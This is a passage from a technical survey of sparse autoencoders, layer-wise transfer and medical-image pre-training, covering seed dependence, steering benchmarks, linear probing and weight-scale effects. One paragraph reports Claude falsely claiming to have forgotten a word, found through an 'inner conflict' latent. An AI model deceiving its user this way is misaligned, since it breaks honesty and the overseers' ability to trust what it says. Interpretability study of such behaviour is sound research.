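In the longer lists, several latents replaced the single one for San Francisco, an effect that researchers call feature splitting. The new latents have narrower meanings and directions close to the old one, so one can reasonably defend the individual latents by comparing the three lists to maps at different scales, all of them accurate. But the number of San Francisco latents depends on the length of the list, as the number of curve latents did in InceptionV1, so this defence doesn't establish how many features the model has for the city.

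The concepts that a longer list of latents adds are fairly predictable. Templeton and colleagues checked several categories of concept, such as animals and chemical elements, and found that a concept usually had its own latent if it occurred in the text more often than about once per N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion working latents. The model may represent a rarer concept through a combination of latents, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City, so a missing latent doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

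Absorption is a more awkward problem, because it leaves unexpected gaps in when a latent activates. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The L1 penalty helps to explain this. Suppose the model encodes "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents can reconstruct the vector for a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. This lowers the penalty but leaves the general "starts with L" latent inactive on "lion". Anyone using that latent to detect words starting with L would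 miss "lion", even though the model had encoded its first letter. The Arabic latent had similar gaps. It was often inactive on the prefix "al-", where another latent for Arabic script was active.

### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE uncovers a model's own list of features, training it twice should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small public language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the SAEs' starting weights.

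The latents come in no particular order, so a standard matching algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, maximizing the average similarity. The algorithm ran once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and the cosine of the angle between the partners was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions.

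By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, an average of about 35 per cent of each one's latents appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the directions of the two were almost perpendicular. A single SAE therefore misses meaningful latents that another run would find, although latents that turned up in more runs tended to have better labels.

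It is uncertain how much this matters for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 42 per cent figure comes from TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which Anthropic used, and earlier studies of such SAEs had reported more than 90 per cent overlap for GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap, but longer lists of features reduced it, and Anthropic's lists were far longer than any in these experiments.

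There can be several good ways to divide the same activations into parts, so a latent isn't false just because it appears with one seed and not another. But seed dependence does undermine the idea of a complete list of features, which some researchers had hoped to check in order to conclude, for example, that a model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but doesn't list the features the model really uses.

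### Interpretable latents from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input. A third used the weights from before training began. They trained TopK SAEs on each version, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had a version of Llama 3.1 label the latents and score the labels by fuzzing.

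In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the token was a repeat. Labels for this version scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

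A random network can still produce meaningful latents because its input has structure. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths, few of which are non-zero. A random layer W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active whenever the word "bridge" appears. The label "the word 'bridge'" will be correct, but it describes something in the text that the network did not have to learn.

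Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, while latents in the random networks continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The usual scores don't show this difference because simple and abstract latents can score equally well. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier research on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

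A random network could easily produce a latent with high specificity for the English words "Golden Gate", but nothing in such a network would cause the English name, the Greek name and a photograph to share a direction. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's responses across languages and images are therefore much better evidence than its specificity that training created the feature.

### Comparisons with probes and prompts

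Another test of latents is whether they do a job better than simpler tools. Templeton and colleagues made a first comparison with seven latents that steered Claude successfully. For each one, they built a rival direction by averaging the activations on one or two texts about the concept and subtracting the average on texts without it. The rival direction worked about as well as the latent in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy and errors in code. They acknowledged that someone with more examples might do as well or better without an SAE.

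*AxBench* (2025) systematically compared SAEs with simple baselines and prompting on Google's Gemma 2 models. In its steering test, a model must follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a given concept. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of carrying out the instruction would therefore fail. SAEs did poorly compared with simple baselines, and asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked far better than changing its activations.

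Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that probes built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests unlike those in their training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that *AxBench* had tested the labels as much as the latents. They steered Gemma 2 9B with the latents that best matched Stack Exchange tags, chose a separate strength for each latent, and scored the results with *AxBench*'s method. With tags from several of the site's forums, the latents came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. The latents nearly matched prompting at including the concept but scored lower overall, mainly because steering damaged fluency or the model's ability to follow instructions.

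The reply shows that some well-labelled latents, though not necessarily most, have the effects their labels predict. Jørgensen and Hansen selected up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. When they tried 100 random latents with the usual automatic labels, the results were about as poor as in *AxBench*. Choosing a strength for each latent may also have helped, since *AxBench* used one strength for all. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it more useful for checking a label than for running a product. They also consider the comparison with prompts somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

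### The method in late 2026

By late 2026, few researchers still treated an SAE's list of features as the model's true inventory. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend the method, write that the early optimism has faded. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list dead, duplicated, split, absorbed and seed-dependent latents as known failures. Doubts about seed dependence continue in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose subtitle states that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

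Researchers have kept the sparse list but changed what its entries describe. Transcoders use latents to predict a layer's output from its input, so the latents describe a step of the computation and not just its result. Crosscoders learn one list for several layers, or for a model before and after fine-tuning. Block-sparse methods let an entry cover several directions.

SAEs remain most useful when nobody knows what to look for. If the concept is known and labelled examples are available, a probe or a prompt usually takes fewer resources and works better. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a latent for inner conflict that was active just before Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Nobody had thought to build a probe for inner conflict. When the researchers fixed the latent at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.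 For this kind of discovery, the SAE's list of latents doesn't have to be complete or unique, as long as someone tests the candidates.

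## Two halves of ImageNet: which layers transfer

A label describes what a feature does in the network that learned it. Researchers can test whether the feature helps with another task without labelling it. They copy the layers containing the feature to a new network, freeze them and train the remaining layers on the new task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues did this for each layer of an image classifier in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014).

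Networks trained on photographs almost always learn striped edge filters and blobs of colour in their first layer, whatever the task. In the last layer, each unit stands for one class of the source task. Yosinski and colleagues called features general to the extent that another task can use them, and specific otherwise. They wanted to know where in the network features change from general to specific, and whether the change is sudden.

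### Giving a network its own layers back

They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabby to cheetah, so each set usually got six or seven of them, and the two tasks were similar. Training an eight-layer convolutional network on each set produced baseA and baseB. The researchers then copied the first n layers of one of these into a new network, for every n from 1 to 7, and trained the rest from random weights. With n = 3 and B as the target task, the networks were:

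| Network | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| baseB | Trained on B | Trained on B |
| A3B | Copied from baseA, frozen | New, trained on B |
| B3B | Copied from baseB, frozen | New, trained on B |
| A3B+ | Copied from baseA, fine-tuned on B | New, trained on B |
| B3B+ | Copied from baseB, fine-tuned on B | New, trained on B |

A3B is the transfer network, and B3B is the control, which reuses layers from baseB. The features in those layers cannot be specific to the wrong task, because baseB learned them on B. They also contain everything the task needs, since putting the original upper layers back on top would restore baseB's full accuracy. If B3B still scores below baseB, training must have failed to find equally good upper layers the second time.

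Yosinski and colleagues attribute this failure to co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other while they train together, and an upper layer that starts from random weights can't always recover the arrangement once the lower layer is frozen. The control therefore splits the total loss from transfer into two parts:

co-adaptation loss = accuracy of baseB − accuracy of BnB

specificity loss = accuracy of BnB − accuracy of AnB

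BaseB classified 62.5 per cent of the validation images correctly. The other networks compared with it as follows.

| Layers copied and frozen | Control (BnB) | Transfer (AnB) | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | – |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Nearly back to baseline | Clear loss, about 8 points at layer 7 | Specificity |

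Without the control, the accuracy losses at layers 3 to 5 would have been mostly misread as evidence of task-specific features. It makes sense that the control recovers near the top, because with seven layers copied, only the last one has to be retrained, and fitting a single softmax layer to fixed inputs has no poor local solutions.

The calculation assumes that baseA's layers are as co-adapted as baseB's, which is reasonable for random halves of the same dataset. The loss from co-adaptation also depends on the training method, so a better method could reduce it without changing the features. Each network took 9.5 days to train on a GPU, so there were few runs for each layer.

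### Fine-tuning, distant tasks and random weights

Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the control's drop in accuracy, so BnB+ performed about as well as baseB. AnB+ did better than baseB, by an average of 1.6 points over all values of n and 2.1 points when n was at least five. This was surprising because engineers had mainly used transfer when the target dataset was small, and B was large. AnB+ had trained for twice as many steps as baseB, but it also beat BnB+, which had trained for as long as AnB+, by 1.4 points over all values of n and 1.7 points when n was at least five.

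Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the effect of training on A lasted through 450,000 further training steps on B. This benefit may not come only from the learned features, because copied weights also have a useful scale. Later experiments on medical images separated the effect of scale from that of the features.

To make the tasks less alike, the researchers put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 natural classes in the other. They sorted most classes using an existing hierarchy of word meanings and the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made and volcanoes as natural. With this split, accuracy at the last copied layer fell about 25 points below the baseline, compared with 8 points for the random halves. Whether a layer is general therefore depends partly on the target task.

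Even features from the distant task beat random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze random weights in the first one or two layers, accuracy fell quickly, and with three or more random layers it was close to chance. Earlier work on smaller networks had found random filters almost as good as learned ones. The researchers were cautious about the difference because their network with three random layers had failed to train at all, and other settings might have worked better.

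How well features transfer between two tasks can also depend on which task the network learned first. *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (Fayek, Cavedon and Wu, 2018) reports similar layer-by-layer tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of pictures of everyday objects and animals, and on photographs of house numbers. Features learned from the CIFAR pictures transferred better to house numbers than house-number features did to CIFAR, although the network for house numbers had trained on about 598,000 images and each CIFAR network on only 45,000. In a second experiment, on recognising speech and the emotions in it, two quite different architectures gave similar results, so the pair of tasks mattered more than the design of the network.

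### The best layer for a linear head

A layer can be general in Yosinski and colleagues' sense and still be almost useless to a linear head. In A2B, six new layers could learn to distinguish dog breeds using edges, but a linear head placed directly on layer 2 has no layers in between to do this. The usual summary of these results, that early layers are general and late layers are specific, can therefore mislead an engineer who reuses a network by linear probing. If the last layers are too specific and the first ones too far from a usable form, the best layer for linear probing should often lie in the middle.

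In language models, an intermediate layer usually transfers better than the last one. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often about halfway through. The last layer of a language model has to encode a prediction of the next token, which is specific to the source task. The first layers may be specific too. A review, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), links the first and last layers to the processing of a particular language and the intermediate ones to concepts.

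The evidence from vision was less consistent. Skean and colleagues also tested five vision models on ImageNet, and in four of them accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The exception, AIM, predicts the next patch of a picture as a language model predicts the next token. They concluded that this autoregressive training gives intermediate layers their advantage.

However, other kinds of training can produce the same advantage. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) learns by matching pictures with text, and its best general-purpose representations are also in its intermediate layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites networks trained to colour photographs, whose middle layers were the most useful for classification.

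Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, offered an explanation for the conflict. The pre-training data of the models that Skean and colleagues tested on ImageNet already included ImageNet, so it was no disadvantage for the last layers to be specific to those pictures. Odonnat and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet and probed its layers on 11 other benchmarks. The less the target pictures resembled the training data, the worse the last layers did relative to the intermediate ones. Fine-tuning the model on a target dataset made the last layer the best again.

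This fits the 2014 finding that late layers specialise, and adds that this specialisation is harmless when the target resembles the source. But the researchers had no direct measure of resemblance. They ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which also reflects how hard each dataset is.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a cleaner test. It covers more than 144,000 linear probes trained on 15 vision models and nine language models. One experiment trained probes on clean pictures and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions. Although the classes stayed the same, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption grew worse. Across ordinary vision datasets, the last layer was still most often the best. In the language models, the best layer was 50 to 70 per cent of the way through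 the network.

The probe's position within a layer also mattered. Each transformer layer contains an attention step followed by a small two-layer network, and researchers normally probe the residual stream after both. At 60 per cent depth in the nine language models, this standard choice beat the last layer by only about half a point on average and was worse in one model. At the same depth, probing the normalised vector that enters the small network gained 2.0 to 3.5 points. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the depth and position after seeing results on the same benchmark.

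In vision models, choosing the best place to probe helped more on harder datasets, with a correlation of 0.87 between the gain and the standard probe's error. This is partly because easier datasets leave less room for improvement. One model already classified 99.7 per cent of flower photographs correctly with the standard probe, so no other choice could have gained more than 0.3 percentage points.

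The best layer to use depends on the model and the task. In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that process video, some of which also process text. In six, an intermediate layer beat the last one on at least one classification or clustering task. The largest difference was in Google's Gemma 4, where layer 13 scored 0.168 higher than the last layer on a clustering measure that runs from 0 to 1. But two models built to produce embeddings, which are vectors for comparing items, did best at or near their last layer. Late layers were also generally best for finding the video that matches a text.

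An engineer with no labels for the new task can choose a layer from the geometry of its activations. On average in that study, the layer chosen by the best geometric measure scored 1.4 points below the best layer, while the last layer scored 2.5 points below it. Trying several layers on a small labelled sample is therefore still safer.

### Reuse when tasks are correlated

*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) controls the similarity of two tasks exactly, whereas the split into man-made and natural classes changed it only roughly. Each picture shows two digits side by side. Alice trains a network to name the left digit, and Bob trains a new head on her frozen layers to name the right one. The right digit is the same as the left with probability β and is otherwise random, so the correlation between the two tasks equals β.

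Bob's accuracy rose steadily with β. Some of this rise does not require features from the right half, because repeating the left digit gives the correct answer with probability β + (1 − β)/10, which is 55 per cent when β is 0.5.

Alice's network may also use the right half when the tasks are correlated. In Mohamud and Brink's smallest model, Alice's answer depends only on an input x₁ and Bob's only on x₂, and Alice's network has one hidden unit, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the inputs are uncorrelated, training sets w₂ to zero and Bob can learn nothing from the unit. If they are almost identical, weight decay favours using both, because the squares of two weights of ½ sum to ½, while the square of a single weight of 1 is 1. Alice's network then learns a nonzero w₂, which is useful to Bob even though her own task doesn't require it.

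In the digit experiments, Bob beat chance even when β was zero. With fully connected networks, Bob correctly identified about 49 per cent of the right-hand digits when both digits were handwritten and about 19 per cent when both were house numbers, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Bob still beat chance when Alice's weights from the right half started at zero, because training changed them enough to let some information through.

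Retraining more of Alice's layers improved Bob's results, and it helped most when the correlation was low. This agrees with the earlier layer-by-layer results, since the upper layers are most closely fitted to Alice's task.

Mohamud and Brink then tried photographs. A network that Alice had trained to tell dogs from cats could also tell camels from beds quite accurately without further training. It did slightly worse than chance at telling coffee from coins until Bob trained a new head. The researchers suggest that the network could tell camels from beds because dogs and camels tend to appear outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. They did not measure this, and a simpler explanation is that a camel looks more like a dog than a bed does.

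### Equal source accuracy, unequal reuse

High accuracy on the source task did not guarantee that Alice's network would be useful to Bob. When the left digit was handwritten, the right one was a house number and β was zero, her fully connected network was about 98 per cent accurate, but Bob's head reached only about 20 per cent.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, developed a theory of which distinctions a representation must keep. They start from a family of future tasks, H, and treat two inputs as equivalent if every task in H has the same answer for both:

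x ~ x′ if h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H.

A representation needs to separate two inputs only if some task in the family has different answers for them. If it gives both inputs the same activations, no head can perform that task perfectly. Adding tasks to the family can add distinctions that the representation must keep, but never removes any.

In a small example from their experiments, each input is in one of three states, called match, mismatch and unknown, and each task is a question about a pair of inputs.

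| Family of future tasks | States the representation must separate |
|---|---|
| Is either input a match? | Match from the other two |
| Is either input unknown? | Unknown from the other two |
| Both questions above | All three |
| Are both inputs in the same state? | All three |

A network that merges mismatch with unknown could answer the first row's question perfectly but would fail on the last row's, because it could not tell two mismatches from one mismatch and one unknown. The table also suggests why transfer can work better in one direction. A network trained on the last question has all the distinctions the first one needs, but the reverse is not true.

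To test the effect of such distinctions, Meng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. Both networks in a pair learned the source task, and one also learned to predict the states that the planned future tasks would depend on. Across nine pairs, the average difference in source performance was 0.0036. When the layers were frozen and only a few labels were available for the new tasks, the networks with the extra training scored 0.1718 higher on average. In a related experiment, networks trained to predict random or shuffled states did much worse than those trained on the real ones, so the benefit depended on which states the networks learned to predict.

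These results prove that source accuracy does not determine how well a network can be reused. They don't show how often two ordinary networks with equal accuracy differ by that much, because the researchers designed one network in each pair to keep the relevant distinctions.

The extra training can even be harmful if future tasks need something else. Meng and colleagues tested 15 networks that all had perfect source accuracy on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. On a different family of rules, the networks trained only on the source task did better than those with extra training by about 0.037, so no single ranking of networks by general usefulness could be right for both families.

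The network must also encode a distinction consistently for a head to use it. In the two-pixel network, (0.7, 0) means that the right side is brighter and (0, 0.7) means that the left side is. Suppose someone swaps the two activations for half of the pictures. Anyone with a list of the swapped pictures could undo the swaps, so the distinction is not lost, but a head without the list receives (0.7, 0) for both kinds of picture and can only guess which side is brighter.

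Meng and colleagues did something similar to a trained network with a reuse score of 0.410. Applying one reversible change to all samples left the score the same. It fell to 0.345 with two different conventions across the samples, to 0.184 with eight, and to 0.015 when the convention varied from sample to sample. Reversing the changes restored the original score. The scrambling was artificial, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training causes anything so severe. A milder case occurs in Othello-GPT, where the direction that encodes black discs reverses with every turn.

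A simple head can also fail on a consistent representation that contains all the information it needs. Suppose the task is to say whether two bits differ. A linear head can be perfect if the representation keeps only the answer. If the representation keeps both bits, it contains more information, but a linear head can get at most three of the four cases right.

The exact theory fits such examples better than photographs, because two different photographs rarely produce exactly the same activations. In practice, what matters is how easily a head can recover a distinction from limited data. Meng and colleagues varied this by adding a training target that separated the five narrow classes within each broad CIFAR-100 class to different degrees. As the target went from separating none of the five to all of them, reuse rose from 0.267 to 0.321 in one architecture and from 0.281 to 0.326 in another,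 while source performance stayed closely matched.

The number of labels for the target task makes a large difference. In the experiments with match, mismatch and unknown, learning to predict the states improved reuse by 0.17 when there were 1 to 16 labelled examples of each state. With the full set of labels, the gain was 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero.

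## Medical images: benefits of pre-training other than reused features

Labelled medical scans are scarce, so engineers usually build a diagnostic network by fine-tuning one pre-trained on ImageNet. Shared features, the usual explanation of transfer, are a less obvious explanation here because ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, while a diagnosis can depend on small changes in texture. Tiny red dots in a photograph of the retina are a sign of diabetic retinopathy, which damages the eye's blood vessels, and a white patch in a chest X-ray can mean pneumonia. If ImageNet features are of little use for such details, any benefit of pre-training must come from something else in the copied weights.

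### Small gains on large datasets

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 250,000 retinal photographs and on 223,000 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They trained each network from random weights and from ImageNet weights, and repeated both three times. Two of the networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were standard designs. The other four were simple convolutional networks with a twentieth to a third as many weights.

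The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent. The retinal task was to find patients who needed to see a specialist.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet accuracy (top five guesses) | Retina AUC, random start | Retina AUC, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 92% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
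| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 93.9% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| Largest simple network | 8.5 million | 77.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Smallest simple network | 1.1 million | 73.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

On retinal images, pre-training added at most 0.3 points, and the smallest network came within a point of the standard designs despite being far worse at ImageNet. On chest X-rays, pre-training changed ResNet-50's scores by about a point or less, raising them for some conditions and lowering them for others. The smallest network, however, gained five points on one condition, oedema.

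With only 5,000 retinal images, pre-training raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2 to 94.6 per cent, while two of the simple networks both started at 93.6 and rose to 93.9 and 93.7. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pre-training mainly helps networks that are too large for the data. ResNet-50's size explains why it did worst from a random start, but it did best when pre-trained, so its ImageNet weights more than offset the disadvantage of its size.

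### The scale of the weights

To find out what the pre-trained weights contribute, Raghu and colleagues replaced them with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance in each layer. The new weights had the same scale as the pre-trained ones but none of their features. ResNet-50 still learned faster from these weights than from an ordinary random start, so part of the speed-up from pre-training did not come from reused features. Shuffling the pre-trained weights instead gave about the same speed.

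Starting from matched weights also improved accuracy when data were scarce. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3 per cent from ordinary random weights, 94.4 from matched weights and 94.8 from the pre-trained ImageNet weights. Matching the scale alone therefore gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pre-training. With 100,000 images, the three scores were within 0.2 points.

The scale of the weights matters because its effect on the gradients compounds from layer to layer during backpropagation. A gradient that grows by 10% at every layer is 117 times larger after 50 layers, while one that shrinks by 10% at every layer falls to about 0.5% of its original size. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, measured gradients in ResNet-50 and found that they grew quickly as they passed back through a random network but stayed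 steady in a pre-trained one. The pre-trained weights were particularly small along the directions in which the gradients were largest, so overall scale doesn't fully explain the difference.

Some ImageNet features did speed up training. When Raghu and colleagues copied different numbers of layers from the ImageNet network and initialized the rest randomly, the first layer gave the largest single gain. But striped filters generated from a formula worked just as well in that layer, so even this gain did not require ImageNet.

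They also found that ResNet-50's first layer stayed close to its starting point even when that starting point was random. A large network can fit the data without changing its early layers much, whether or not they contain anything useful. This weakens the common argument for reuse that a layer must be useful if fine-tuning hardly changes it.

### Shuffling the images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) altered the target images instead of the weights. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 50,000 images from each of four sets: CheXpert, and photographs, clip art and quick sketches of the same 345 kinds of object. Pre-training on ImageNet improved the final result on all four, most of all on the photographs. On clip art it raised accuracy from 57.9 to 74.3 per cent.

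They then cut each picture into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave parts of an object intact. Single-pixel blocks turn the picture into coloured noise with the same pixel values but no edges or shapes, so the pre-trained features should be useless.

For photographs and clip art, the advantage of pre-training shrank as the blocks became smaller, as expected if the advantage came from reused features, but for sketches it did not shrink. The effect on training speed was clearer, as smaller blocks drastically slowed the randomly initialized networks but had little effect on the pre-trained ones.

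Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that transfer depends both on features and on low-level statistics of the data, meaning the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves. Their experiment does not establish that low-level statistics matter, because shuffling the target images also leaves the scale of the pre-trained weights unchanged, and well-scaled initial weights could speed up training whatever the images' pixel values.

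Another of their experiments supports the idea that the gains in speed and accuracy have partly separate causes. They saved the ImageNet network at many points during pre-training and fine-tuned each saved copy. The gain in speed began to level off after about 10 passes through ImageNet, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about 60.

### Testing for a shared low-loss region

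Each possible setting of a network's weights can be pictured as a point in a landscape whose height is the network's error, or loss. A wide, low area is called a basin. To test whether two trained networks with weights Θ₁ and Θ₂ lie in the same basin, an experimenter builds a series of networks with weights

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂

for values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures the accuracy of each without any more training. If accuracy stays level all the way, the two networks share a basin. If it drops in between, there is a barrier.

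Barriers can arise even between two perfect networks. For example, a network that outputs w₂w₁x and should output x is perfect with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. The weights (2, ½) are also perfect, and the point halfway between them and (1, 1) outputs 1.125x, which is nearly right.

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, whether the target was photographs, sketches or chest X-rays. Some of the networks in between performed slightly better than both ends. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them even when both started from the same random weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to prevent a barrier. The ImageNet weights seem to lie in or near a basin that is good for the new task.

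The basin also extends across tasks. When researchers interpolated between the weights of a network fine-tuned on photographs and one fine-tuned on clip art, accuracy rose in the middle. Engineers can use this to combine networks. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) merges networks for different kinds of medical image and cites their shared ImageNet pre-training as a reason the merged weights should still work.

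A shared basin is less clearly a benefit separate from features. Pairs of fine-tuned networks also had much more similar activations than pairs trained from random weights, and made more of the same mistakes. Two networks that keep the same features would probably stay close together, so the interpolation test cannot show whether the cause is the shared basin or the shared features.

### When features account for more of the gain

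Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison of random, matched and ImageNet weights on five medical datasets and four architectures. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The metric varies by dataset, but higher is always better.

| Target images | ResNet-50: random, matched, ImageNet | DeiT-S: random, matched, ImageNet |
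|---|---|---|
| Retinas (3,662) | 0.845, 0.848, 0.888 | 0.684, 0.721, 0.894 |
| Skin (25,331) | 0.664, 0.635, 0.795 | 0.576, 0.607, 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.796, 0.794, 0.800 | 0.740, 0.734, 0.792 |
| Lymph-node tissue (327,680) | 0.948, 0.959, 0.960 | 0.921, 0.916, 0.962 |

The difference in performance between random and matched weights measures the effect of scale. The difference between matched and ImageNet weights measures the effect of everything else in the weights, and Matsoukas and colleagues attribute this effect to reused features. For ResNet-50 on lymph-node tissue, scale accounts for 0.011 of the total 0.012 gain. On skin images, matched weights did worse than ordinary random ones, so scale accounts for none of the gain.

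DeiT-S depended on the real ImageNet weights for every dataset. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, but a transformer has to learn this from data, and even the largest medical datasets may be too small for that. When it started from matched weights, DeiT-S never learned to focus on small neighbourhoods. Most of the useful ImageNet weights were in its early layers, and the first five of its 12 blocks did about as well as the whole network.

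Matsoukas and colleagues concluded that reused features matter more when the target dataset is small, when it resembles ImageNet and when the architecture has few built-in assumptions. They regard the 2019 result as an isolated case that involved convolutional networks and large datasets unlike ImageNet. Their evidence for the effect of architecture is strong, but the effects of size and resemblance are harder to separate because their two largest datasets were also the two least like ImageNet.

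The two studies' results also still differ for small sets of retinal images. Scale recovered about 73 per cent of ResNet-50's gain with Raghu and colleagues' 10,000 images, but only 7 per cent with the 3,662 images here. The studies used different images, resolutions and scores, and results from random starts varied a good deal between runs, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for small datasets in general.

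### Transfer between tasks with nothing in common

The difference in results between matched and ImageNet weights would measure feature reuse only if matching destroyed nothing but the features. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) tested transfer with no meaningful features to reuse. They gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They pre-trained a network with six convolutional layers and a linear head on one set of random labels, then fine-tuned it on another.

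They took the steepest point of the training curve as the time at which the network had memorised the second set. After about five passes through the first set, each further pass saved roughly one pass through the second. This was also roughly true when the two sets contained different photographs. When the network was pre-trained on images of random noise, each pass at first saved more than one pass later, but the benefit soon levelled off. The noise did not share the photographs' pixel statistics, so pre-training can speed up later training without shared pixel statistics.

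To find which pre-trained weights provide the benefit, Yu and Guth kept one type at a time and reset all the others to their starting values. Keeping only the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers, preserved very little of the benefit. Keeping only the convolutional layers preserved a substantial part, as did keeping only the head.

They then shrank the weights they had kept back to their original overall size, without changing their relative values.

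| Weights kept | Growth in size during pre-training on random labels | Benefit after correcting the size |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 23.7 times | None |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 times | Nearly unchanged |

So the benefit of transferring the head came entirely from the size of its weights, although it had seemed to come from something the head had learned. Larger weights in the head pass larger gradients back to the layers below, which makes those layers change faster at a fixed learning rate. A higher learning rate might have had a similar effect. Yu and Guth recommend checking for the effect of weight size in every transfer experiment.

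Part of the benefit from the convolutional layers came from the covariance of each layer's weights, WᵀW/n for a layer with n units, which shows the input directions that the units as a group respond to most strongly. Yu and Guth found that some of the benefit remained when they kept the covariance and reset everything else about the weights, but that it disappeared when they reset only the covariance. The size of the weights did not explain the benefit.

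This complicates the 2022 results, because matching only the mean and variance of a layer's weights destroys their covariance as well as their features. Some of the gain that Matsoukas and colleagues attributed to features could therefore come from structure that a network can acquire even from noise, though probably not most of it. Yu and Guth measured only how quickly one small network memorised data, whereas the gains on skin and retinal images were in accuracy on new images.

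### Pre-training for medical images in 2025 and 2026

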